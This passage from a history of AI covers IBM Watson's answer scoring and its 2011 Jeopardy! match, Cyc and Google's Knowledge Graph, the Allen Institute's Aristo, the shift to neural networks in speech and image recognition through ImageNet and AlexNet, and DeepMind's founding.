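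In the last step, Watson combined the scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. It multiplied each score by a weight, added the results and a fixed offset, and converted the total *t* with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This method is called logistic regression. The scores, weights and offset below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Evidence | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the clue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
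| Longest similar stretch | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Matching grammatical role | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total, with an offset of −4 | | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Confidence | | 90% | 14% |

Watson would choose Nixon and press the buzzer if 90% was above its threshold. A separate program set the threshold according to the state of the game, lowering it when Watson was behind and needed to take chances.

IBM trained the real weights on 25,000 clues from old programmes rather than setting them by hand, according to Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, by Gondek, Lally and colleagues, reports that the training data held 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, with 550 numbers describing each pair. In the main stages of training, wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1. The team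 also tried support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks for this step, but logistic regression consistently did better.

That result is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because other programs had already done the difficult work of turning language into a few hundred useful numbers by this stage. A logistic regression is the same calculation as a single unit of a neural network with an S-shaped function. Watson's scorers were hand-designed features, and only the last step learned how to weigh them, an arrangement Yann LeCun had complained about in 2009.

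Having so many scorers helped when one kind of evidence was misleading. For the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", a simple search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. Scorers that used geography and the reliability of sources favoured Argentina, the correct answer. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A scorer that compared dates eliminated Thoreau, who lived in the nineteenth century.

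The scorers could also be wrong. Ferrucci's (2010) slides, titled *Building Watson* like the team's article, used a clue asking for the "liquid" around a cell's nucleus. The scorer for answer types rated plasma 0.7 as a liquid and cytoplasm, the correct answer, only 0.2. A passage describing cytoplasm as a fluid helped correct this, because Watson had learned from large amounts of text that a fluid is often a liquid.

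### Measured progress and the 2011 match

The IBM team measured precision, the share of attempted clues that a system gets right, as the system attempted more or fewer of the clues. Four people had developed IBM's existing question-answering system over six years, and it ranked among the best in a US government evaluation. After the team spent a month adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of a sample of 500 clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, its precision was only 47%.

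By the end of 2008, Watson got about 70% right when it attempted the 70% of clues it was most confident about. By 2010 it got about 85% right, or about 60 correct answers from 70 attempts in every 100 clues. Winners of past games typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% and got 92% of those right. These comparisons somewhat favour Watson, because the human figures include only clues on which the player beat two opponents to the buzzer, while Watson could choose its easiest clues from the whole set.

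An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. Because the scorers could work on different candidates at the same time, IBM spread the job over 2,880 processor cores and brought the time down to about three seconds.

Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, tested what Watson's 50 evidence scorers contributed. The full system answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly when it had to attempt all of them. Without any of the scorers it answered 50.0%, though removing any single one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Clue analysis and search were therefore enough to answer half the clues, and weighing the evidence, some of it about grammar, dates and places, added the other 21 points. This only partly fits Haigh's description of Watson in Communications of the ACM as finding phrases in its database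 that were statistically similar to the question.

In the televised match, Watson played two games against Jennings and Brad Rutter. After the first, according to the Associated Press (2011), Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The match is a much weaker measure of Watson's ability than the tests on thousands of clues. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out that a few games are too small a sample and that winnings depend heavily on betting and luck.

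Watson's best-known mistake came on the final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a war hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports the explanation that David Ferrucci, who led the project, gave at a conference that June. Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. With confidence that low, it would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but every player has to answer the last one.

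Ferrucci also explained why Watson did not simply rule out cities outside the United States. Hard rules of this sort tended to do more harm than good. For example, the team had once made a rule that answers in a category about months must be one of the twelve calendar months, and Watson then missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

Watson's success was poor evidence for hand-built knowledge. In his slides, Ferrucci listed "Large Hand-Crafted Models won't cut it" as an assumption, on the grounds that such models are slow, narrow and brittle. Watson could look up an answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. Much of its more organised knowledge came from PRISMATIC, a collection of facts that other programs had extracted from text. For example, a program would read a sentence calling Aachen a German city and record that Aachen is a city.

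### IBM's attempts to sell Watson

In January 2014, a few weeks before the DeepMind sale, IBM announced a new division, the Watson Group. IBM planned to give it 2,000 staff and $1 billion of investment, including $100 million for start-ups that built products on Watson. MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Watson had so far brought in less than $100 million, far below IBM's targets.

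Medicine was Watson's most ambitious and most difficult use. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York was working with IBM on a program to advise on cancer treatment. Its researchers reported in 2013 that Watson found all the key facts in a patient's records less than half the time. Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and inconsistent terms, and the centre's staff spent much of their time coding cases by hand so that Watson could learn from them. Given clean data, Watson consistently recommended the treatment in the written guidelines. This did not impress Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist there, because much simpler software could do the same.

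For *Jeopardy!*, Watson had trained on thousands of old clues, each a short, well-written sentence with an undisputed answer. It lost these advantages in medicine, where patient records are long and untidy and doctors may disagree about the right treatment. IBM's commercial teams also seem to have tested their medical work less rigorously than the researchers had tested the quiz system.

IBM kept investing in Watson for some years. Fortune (2015) reported that a new Watson health business near Boston would start with about 700 people. A month later IBM was putting another $1 billion into a consulting group to sell the technology, and Fortune reported that the company was still looking for ways to make money from Watson. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, dropped its Watson project after spending about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell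 most of the health business to an investment firm. In 2023 it launched watsonx, a set of tools for companies that want to use language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

According to IBM's own, more cheerful history, about 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson. The history also lists uses such as weather forecasting and measuring water use from satellite pictures, which have little to do with answering quiz clues. By then Watson was a brand name for many products, so the 70% figure is almost no help in working out what happened to the system that won in 2011.

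### Cyc and Google's Knowledge Graph

Cyc was a much older project and the purest example of AI built on stored knowledge. Douglas Lenat started it in Austin, Texas, in 1984, while expert systems were still booming. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, citing, for example, a medical program that diagnosed measles in a rusty car. To fix this, he had people write down, in formal logic, the everyday knowledge that authors leave out because every reader has it.

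A program can then combine facts. If Cyc holds the facts that Ann is Bob's mother, that every mother is a parent and that parents are older than their children, it can conclude that Ann is older than Bob, though nobody entered that fact. It can also list the steps, as MYCIN could. But each new subject needs more entries, and most everyday generalisations have exceptions that somebody must also write down.

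Lenat's company, Cycorp, continued the work for decades and sold the system to businesses and government agencies. The system did not produce the general common sense that Lenat had hoped for, and Haigh counts efforts to encode background knowledge systematically among AI's failures. That seems a fair judgment of Lenat's original goal, though a little harsh on a system that had paying customers. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models so that Cyc's logic could check the models' output.

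Google's Knowledge Graph, launched in 2012, was less ambitious and far more widely used. It stores facts as links between things, such as Marie Curie and her husband Pierre, or Pierre and his Nobel Prize. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* gives its size as more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts, and its slogan as "things, not strings". A search engine that only matches words treats "taj mahal" as two words. The graph has separate entries for the monument, the musician and the casino, so Google could offer a choice between them and show a summary of the one the user wanted.

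People supplied much of the starting material, including Wikipedia, the CIA's World Factbook and Freebase, a public database that Google had bought in 2010. Google's head of search, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Amit Singhal*, said Freebase had 12 million entries when Google bought it and over 200 million by early 2012.

The IBM team had also looked at Freebase, and found that even a program that reliably recognised its most frequent types of link in a clue would help with at most about 25% of clues. Google's problem was easier because it could choose which facts to show by looking at what people searched for, and when the graph had nothing on a subject, it could still show the usual list of web pages, a fallback that a quiz contestant doesn't have. The Knowledge Graph showed that stored facts were useful at very large scale, but not that a machine could reason with them.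 Google kept the graph, and AI Mode, the version of its search engine introduced in 2025 and built on its Gemini language models, draws on it as well as on web pages.

### The Allen Institute and the argument for explicit knowledge

Paul Allen hired Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, in September 2013 to run a new research institute in Seattle. The Allen Institute for AI opened in 2014 and had 30 researchers by the end of the year. Allen told the New York Times reporter John Markoff that he wanted a system that could "truly reason about knowledge" instead of repeating what people had already written. *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past* (Markoff, 2014) presented the institute as an alternative to the neural networks then popular in Silicon Valley.

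A school science question illustrates Allen's point. Suppose a child has to say which of four objects conducts electricity, and one of them is an iron nail. If no book in a program's library contains the sentence "an iron nail conducts electricity", a program that looks for similar sentences may well find nothing. But a program that has stored the facts that the nail is iron, that iron is a metal and that metals conduct electricity can work out the answer and give the reason.

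Etzioni accepted that machine learning had made great progress in limited areas such as vision and speech, but told Markoff that "A.I. needs knowledge, reasoning and explanation". He thought Watson would soon reach its limits as well. He did not want a doctor that could not explain itself, and imagined Watson telling him that he needed to lose a kidney because the model showed it.

This was not entirely fair to Watson, which could show the passages behind an answer and group its scores under headings such as place, time and reliability of source. For the Chile clue, a user could see why Argentina had scored higher than Bolivia. But Watson could not justify the weights it gave those scores. They were the ones that had worked best on old clues, and a doctor would want a medical reason. Murdock and Tesauro, who had worked on Watson, partly agreed. They wrote that a tool for real decisions would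 be of little use if it found correct answers but could not convince people that they were correct.

Etzioni hoped to combine logic with machine learning rather than return to the AI of the 1980s. The institute's main attempt was Aristo, a program that took school science exams. In September 2014 it scored 60% on the language portion, excluding diagrams, of New York State's test for nine- and ten-year-olds. Xconomy's *Paul Allen’s Artificial Intelligence Push, Research Grants* called the result a D, but notable for the field.

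By 2019 Aristo was correctly answering more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on the state's exam for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds. The biggest gains came after the team added language models. This is strong evidence against Etzioni's forecast, because the institute had itself chosen this test and the method it had doubted contributed most to passing it. The institute then began building its own language models. According to Wikipedia's *Allen Institute for AI*, it released one, OLMo, in February 2024, along with the training data and code, which most companies keep private.

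### Stored knowledge and language models

A language model holds a great deal of knowledge in its weights, but a particular fact is harder to look up or correct there than in a database. The model also lacks information from after its training ended and has not seen a company's private files. For these reasons, developers in 2025 and 2026 commonly connect language models to stores of text. In the basic form, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the text for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. More elaborate systems let the model decide what to search for, read the results and search again.

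The search step is similar to Watson's. After that, one neural network now does the work of Watson's separate programs for grammar, dates, types of answer and weighing evidence. It can also link to its sources, which partly meets Etzioni's demand for explanation. Readers can check whether a source supports the answer, but the model's account of its reasoning may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

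Databases of linked facts are also used alongside these models. A program can look up a price or a family relationship in one and pass the result to the model, which is more reliable than having the model generate it from its training. Lenat's staff spent decades entering knowledge by hand, but GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers released in 2024, uses a language model to do this. The model reads a collection of documents, picks out the people, places and events in them, and builds a graph of how they are connected. The system then uses summaries of that graph to answer questions about the collection as a whole.

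## Speech and image recognition, 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012, neural networks overtook the standard methods of speech recognition, and then those of image recognition, on each field's own benchmarks. Speech recognisers used a network for one part of the system and otherwise changed little, while in image recognition a network replaced nearly the whole system.

### Hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures

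A speech recogniser cuts a recording into frames, usually a hundred a second, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. It then finds the words most likely to have produced those frames. People never say a word at quite the same speed twice, so the program cannot be told in advance which frames belong to which sound.

A hidden Markov model deals with this by treating a word as a sequence of states, each standing for a sound or part of one. At every frame the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, with fixed probabilities. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound. The program scores a word by finding the best way to line up the frames with the word's states.

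Suppose the word "see" has two states, S and EE, and staying in a state and moving to the next each have a probability of 0.5. A recording has three frames, which S fits with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and EE with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. If the speaker moves to EE at the third frame, the total score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.072. Moving at the second frame gives 0.054, so the program keeps 0.072 as the score for "see". The word "she" has the same EE state, but its SH state fits the frames with scores of only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its best total score is 0.0135.

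On sound alone, "see" scores about five times as high as "she". The recogniser then multiplies each score by the word's probability in its context, estimated from large amounts of text, as Jelinek's group at IBM had done. If "she" is ten times as likely as "see" before "said", the program chooses "she".

The numbers for how well a state fits a frame came from Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve centred on a typical value. One bell per state would be too crude, because men, women and children with different accents make the same sound differently, so a mixture adds up several:

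> fit of frame *x* to a state = *c*₁N(*x*; *μ*₁, *σ*₁) + *c*₂N(*x*; *μ*₂, *σ*₂) + …

N is the height of a bell curve with centre *μ* and spread *σ*, and each *c* is the share of one curve. Training alternates between estimating which curve probably produced each frame and moving each curve towards its frames.

A sound also changes with its neighbours, so the "t" in "tea" differs from the "t" in "tree". English has about 40 sounds, which gives about 64,000 combinations of a sound and its two neighbours. That was too many to train separately, so engineers pooled similar ones. Microsoft's recogniser for telephone calls had 9,304 states after pooling, each with 40 bell curves over 39 measurements. Each curve needed 39 centres, 39 spreads and a weight, which made 29.4 million adjustable numbers in all.

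Juang and Rabiner (1991), in *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, attributed the popularity of these models to their precise statistical framework and the ready supply of training algorithms. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) reported that almost all recognisers of continuous speech with large vocabularies still used them. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that commercial programs using this approach, such as Dragon Naturally Speaking, could take dictation on a home computer by the end of the 1990s, and that Apple's Siri brought the same basic approach to the iPhone in 2011.

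### Replacing the mixtures with a network

Researchers had tried combining neural networks with hidden Markov models since about 1990. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) explains why this had not caught on. Networks with more than two hidden layers were hard to train, and the improvements over mixtures were small. Mixtures were also easier to train across many ordinary computers and to adapt to a new speaker. Around 1999 many researchers stopped using networks to identify sounds directly and instead used them to supply extra measurements to a mixture system, which let them keep their existing tools.

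Dahl was a doctoral student of Hinton's at Toronto and worked on the new version as an intern at Microsoft. The network takes in 11 frames, the current one and five on each side, and outputs a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model instead needs a measure of how well the sound fits each state. By Bayes' rule, dividing each probability by the state's frequency in the training data gives this measure, up to a factor that is the same for every state. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and a certain part of an "s" sound 0.1. If silence fills 30% of the training frames and that part of "s" only 0.1%, the results are 2 and 100, so the "s" fits far better. The rest of the recogniser then works as before.

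Researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM made the case for the change in a joint paper, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). They argued that mixtures of bell curves were an inefficient way to describe speech. Points close to the surface of a sphere can be described with a centre and a radius, but a mixture needs a great many bell curves to cover the same surface. Each curve is fitted to only a small share of the frames, so the system needs a lot of data. A mixture also assumes that a single curve produced each frame, which is a poor fit for a recording of someone talking over music. Different units of a network can respond to the voice and the music at the same time.

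Engineers had also designed the measurements to suit the mixtures, which work best when the numbers describing a frame vary independently. On TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences, the best network misidentified 22.4% of individual sounds with these measurements and 20.7% with simpler ones that kept more of the original signal. Some of the hand design in speech recognition was therefore needed only because of the mixtures.

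Researchers still needed the older method to train the network, however. Training required a label giving the right state for each frame, and they got these labels by first running a mixture system over the recordings.

### The speech results

The Toronto group began with TIMIT in 2009. Its test has only 192 sentences, and the best network did only modestly better than the best mixture system, getting 20.5% of the sounds wrong instead of 21.7%. Hinton and colleagues warned that gains on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks, but their figures from the three companies show that these gains did. The table gives the percentage of words wrong, except for Bing, where it gives the percentage of whole sentences wrong. A word error is a word that the program misrecognised, missed or added.

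| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Network | Mixtures, same data | Mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, newer test | Microsoft | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Telephone calls, older test | Microsoft | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
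| YouTube videos | Google | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |

The telephone calls come from Switchboard, a public benchmark in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Microsoft's researchers had published their result on it the year before, and that result did most to persuade other speech researchers. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the fall in error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of a third. The comparison slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the mixture system did not adapt to individual speakers. A more elaborate mixture system that did adapt, and was trained on nearly seven times as much speech, reached 18.6%. The network matched the best conventional system with far less training data and a single pass over each recording.

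IBM's gain of 7% is the smallest in the table, and its mixture system was strong and already adapted to speakers. Still, the companies were comparing networks with recognisers they had spent years tuning, so they had little reason to make the older systems look bad.

Microsoft also measured where the improvement on Switchboard came from. A network with one hidden layer that took in one frame at a time got 29.4% of the words wrong, worse than the mixtures. Adding five neighbouring frames on each side cut the error to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers, with the same total number of weights, cut it to 19.6%. Realigning the recordings with the new network and training on the better alignment cut it to 18.6%. So the researchers of the 1990s had been right that shallow networks offered little benefit.

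Training layers in advance on unlabelled data, as Hinton's group had done since 2006, had revived interest in deep networks, but on Switchboard it reduced the error by less than one percentage point. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the overall gain had come from the neighbouring frames and from predicting the thousands of pooled states directly. Choosing the starting weights carefully worked nearly as well as advance training. On Bing voice search, doubling the recordings without transcripts raised the share of sentences recognised correctly only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while doubling the transcribed recordings raised it to 71.7%.

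Networks were slow to run at first, taking 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Storing each weight less precisely and using the processor's fast instructions cut this to about a fifth of a second without losing accuracy. Seide (2013) wrote in a talk abstract, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, that errors on Switchboard had fallen by over 40%, arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field. He was judging his own work, but his claim is reasonable given the figures. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that a Microsoft team including Seide had matched professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong on calls of this kind.

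### Hand-designed features for images

By 2010 the leading image recognition systems had settled on much the same sequence of steps, although the field had no equivalent of the hidden Markov model. A photograph of a fox in snow, 500 pixels wide and 375 high, shows how they worked.

The program first takes patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the photograph. If it takes one every 8 pixels, there are 61 across and 45 down, or 2,745 in all. It describes each patch with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced in 1999. At every pixel, the program measures how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the patch into 16 smaller squares and, in each, adds up the steepness separately for eight compass directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. A patch on the edge of the fox's ear has large values in one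 or two directions, and a patch of snow has almost no large values.

Lowe chose these measurements so that they would change little with lighting or small movements. Making the whole photograph brighter by a fixed amount leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, and scaling the 128 numbers to a standard length removes the effect of contrast. If the fox moves by a pixel or two, most of the edge stays in the same small squares.

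The next step, pooling, turns the patches into a list of numbers of the same length for every photograph. Beforehand, the researchers sort a large sample of patches from other pictures into perhaps 1,000 groups of similar ones, known as visual words. The program assigns each of the fox's patches to the nearest group and counts the patches in each group, which gives a list of 1,000 counts. The counts don't record where each patch was, so a fox with its ears below its feet would produce the same list. To keep some information about position, programs of the time commonly repeated the count for each quarter and each sixteenth of the picture. Together with the whole picture, that makes 21 regions and 21,000 numbers.

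By 2010 the better systems had refined this further. A team from Xerox's European research centre used Fisher vectors, which record how far a picture's patches lie from the centre of each group and how spread out they are, instead of just counting them. With 256 groups and patch descriptions shortened to 64 numbers, each picture is described by 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. Only the last step, usually a support vector machine, learns from the label saying that the picture contains a fox.

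### Support vector machines

A support vector machine gives a picture a score, **w** · **x** + *b*, where **x** is the picture's list of numbers, **w** is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is an offset. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A positive score means "fox" and a negative one means "not fox". Training chooses **w** and *b* to make the following as small as possible:

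> ½‖**w**‖² + *C* × the sum over all examples of max(0, 1 − *y*(**w** · **x** + *b*))

Here *y* is +1 for a fox and −1 for anything else. An example has no penalty if it is on the right side with a score of at least 1 in size, and the penalty grows steadily as it falls short of that. The margin is the strip between the scores of −1 and +1. Its width is 2/‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**, so making ‖**w**‖² smaller widens the margin. The researcher picks the number *C*, which sets how much a misplaced example counts against a wide margin.

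Suppose each picture is described by only two numbers, the fox pictures are at (3, 3) and (4, 3), the others are at (1, 1) and (0, 1), and *C* is 1. The best choice is **w** = (0.5, 0.5) and *b* = −2, which gives the foxes scores of 1 and 1.5 and the others −1 and −1.5. The margin is 2.83 wide, exactly the distance between (3, 3) and (1, 1). Those two examples are the support vectors, and the program would draw the same boundary without the other two. If someone added a picture without a fox at (2, 3), its score of 0.5 would put it on the wrong side and add 1.5 to the total. The program would then look for a boundary with a narrower margin and a smaller penalty.

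A straight boundary cannot separate the cases of XOR, so the perceptron could not learn it. In the early 1990s, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs, where LeCun was also working, noticed that training and scoring need only the dot products between pairs of examples. A program can therefore get around the limits of a straight boundary by replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, such as the square of the dot product.

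In this version of XOR, −1 means off and +1 means on. The answer is yes for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each point has a dot product of 2 with itself and −2 with its opposite, and both squares are 4. Its dot product with each of the other two points is 0. To score a point, the program adds its squared dot products with the two yes points, subtracts those with the two no points and divides by 8. The yes points score (4 + 4)/8 = 1 and the no points score −1, so the machine has learned XOR.

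Squaring the dot product has the same effect as adding new measurements to each example, including the product of its two inputs, which is −1 for yes and 1 for no. A straight boundary in this larger set of measurements separates the yes examples from the no examples. For a picture described by 1,000 numbers, the larger set would have 500,500 measurements, but the program never calculates them. It does 1,000 multiplications, adds the results and squares the total.

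### The ImageNet contest

In 2010 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, led by Fei-Fei Li, started an annual image recognition contest on a scale that vision researchers had not tried before. It had 1,000 categories and over 1.4 million images, while the main earlier contest, PASCAL, had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year. The images came from ImageNet, the organisers' collection of photographs from Flickr and search engines, which they had labelled with help from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' own account of the first five years.

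Each photograph in the classification contest had one label, although it might show several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" could also contain an apple, so a program was allowed to name five categories and was counted as right if any of them matched the label. The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret and marked the entries themselves.

In 2010 a team led by the electronics company NEC won with an error of 28.2%, using SIFT, a second hand-designed feature and a support vector machine. The Xerox team won in 2011 with 25.8%, using its Fisher vectors and a support vector machine for each category. In 2012 the best entry of this kind, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. Some of the categories had changed, so the last two figures are not strictly comparable, but the established approach had evidently stopped improving quickly.

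A team from Toronto won in 2012 with an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% when it also trained on further ImageNet pictures. Tokyo came second, Oxford third with 27.0%, and Xerox, now working with a French national laboratory, fourth with 27.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images. Their 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for Toronto and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo, so chance cannot explain the gap. Toronto also won the contest to locate the object in the image, with an error of 34.2% against Oxford's 50.0%.

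Accounts of the announcement, made at a vision conference in October 2012, are less exact. A vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues more than five years later recalled that the leading three had errors of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68% until Hinton's student presented a result of 17%, from a network of 100 million parameters. The organisers' figures are different, and the network had 60 million parameters, but the researcher was right about the ten-point gap. He also recalled that somebody asked whether the network could cope if the image moved, that the student did not understand the question, and that LeCun answered it from the back of the room. When Li asked LeCun whether these models were so different from his own of the 1980s, he told her they were exactly the same.

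### The winning network

LeCun was nearly right about the design. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers of weights, later known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. Five of the layers are convolutional and three are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

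For the fox, the program shrinks and crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and passes these 150,528 numbers to the network without any hand-designed features. The first layer has 96 small sets of weights, each covering a square of 11 by 11 pixels and applied every 4 pixels across the picture. In training, many of these sets learned to respond to edges at particular angles, much as SIFT does, and others to patches of colour. Later layers combine the results over larger areas, and the last one gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The convolutional layers have only about 2 million of the network's 60 million weights, because they reuse the same weights across the picture.

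The network's units pass on positive sums unchanged, so training corrections do not shrink at every layer as they did with S-shaped functions. On a smaller benchmark, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with these units learned about six times as fast as one with S-shaped units.

The network had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, or 50 weights per image, so it could easily have memorised its examples. To prevent this, the team took random crops of each image and mirrored half of them, which gave 2,048 closely similar versions of each, the same idea as Simard's distorted digits. They also used dropout, a new technique that switches off a random half of the units in two of the large layers at each step of training, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, and the winning entry averaged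 the predictions of five networks.

Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that were designed to draw video games and do thousands of simple calculations at once. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one processor, so Krizhevsky split it between the two.

### Why experts had preferred the older methods

The experts' preference for the older methods was reasonable given the data they had. Caltech 101, one of the first standard image benchmarks, had 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 pictures of each, or about 3,000 in total at most. With 3,000 pictures, a network the size of AlexNet would have about 20,000 weights per picture. SIFT needed no labelled images, because Lowe had built into it what he knew about edges and lighting. With so few examples, that knowledge was more useful than the ability to learn better features.

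Support vector machines also came with a theoretical limit on their errors. Removing an example that is not a support vector and retraining gives the same boundary, so that example is still classified correctly. If 300 of 10,000 examples are support vectors, leaving out each example in turn and testing on it can therefore produce at most 300 mistakes, an error rate of 3%, however many measurements describe each picture. Neural networks had no comparable guarantee, and training one might also stop at a local minimum, where the error was not the lowest possible.

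The objection that neural networks had no guarantee of finding the best solution was weaker than it seemed, because only the last step of the image systems had such a guarantee. The step that sorts patches into visual words can also settle on a poor answer, as can the training of Gaussian mixtures, which speech researchers had relied on for decades. Both fields had long accepted methods without a guarantee when those methods worked.

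A more substantial concern was that researchers should be able to defend each step of a program. A vision researcher could explain why SIFT ignored brightness, but nobody could say what most of AlexNet's 60 million weights were for. Although the contest did not resolve this objection, it showed how much accuracy researchers were losing by preferring steps they could explain.

### Data, computing power and earlier successes

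Every team in 2012 had the same 1.2 million training images, so data alone cannot explain the result. The older systems could learn less from those images, because most of their steps were fixed before any labels were used and only the weights of the final classifier could improve. In the network, training on the labels adjusted every layer. Kernels might have made support vector machines more flexible, but a standard kernel method compares training examples in pairs, and 1.2 million images make about 720 billion pairs. The Xerox team, like most of the leading ones, used linear classifiers on very long feature vectors.

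Deep neural networks would have taken too long to train without enough computing power. Hinton and colleagues estimated that a graphics processor trained speech networks ten to a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor. If the same held for images, AlexNet, which trained in six days, would have taken between two months and a year and a half on ordinary processors, and training usually takes many attempts. Researchers using rival methods had the same chips, and in 2011 a team from Amsterdam used one to train a support vector machine with a kernel.

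Neural networks had read digits and cheques at Bell Labs, and they were winning contests before 2012. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland used them to win competitions in reading connected handwriting in 2009 and in recognising German traffic signs in 2011. On the traffic signs, its networks got 99.46% right and the people tested got 98.84%. But there were only 43 kinds of sign, each roughly in the middle of its picture, so vision researchers could regard the task as a larger version of reading digits. The ImageNet result was harder to dismiss because vision researchers had built the dataset, it contained ordinary photographs, and several of the strongest groups in the field had entered and lost by ten points.

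The field switched quickly to convolutional networks. In 2013 most of the 24 teams in the ImageNet classification contest used them, and the winning error was 11.7%. By then Hinton and his two students had sold their new company to Google in an auction. The older methods lasted longest in a new contest to find every object in a picture. The Amsterdam team won it in 2013 with hand-designed colour features, using a network only to revise the scores. In 2014 Google won both contests with a convolutional network, and its classification error was 6.7%.

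## DeepMind and its Atari-playing program, 2010 to 2013

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010, nearly two years before a neural network won the ImageNet contest. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence. In December 2013 the company published its best-known early result, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

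### The founders and their backers

Hassabis had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had worked as a programmer and in 2003 started a doctorate at the institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber worked. His thesis, on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of such machines. Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Suleyman was an activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to TIME, the three men's mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI, and then to use it to solve humanity's problems.

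DeepMind's backers included Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, who became an adviser to the company. Thiel liked the idea in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he would not invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The company had no revenue, so his objection to the price is easy to understand, but "mainstream" is surprising given how Legg remembers other researchers reacting to talk of AGI.

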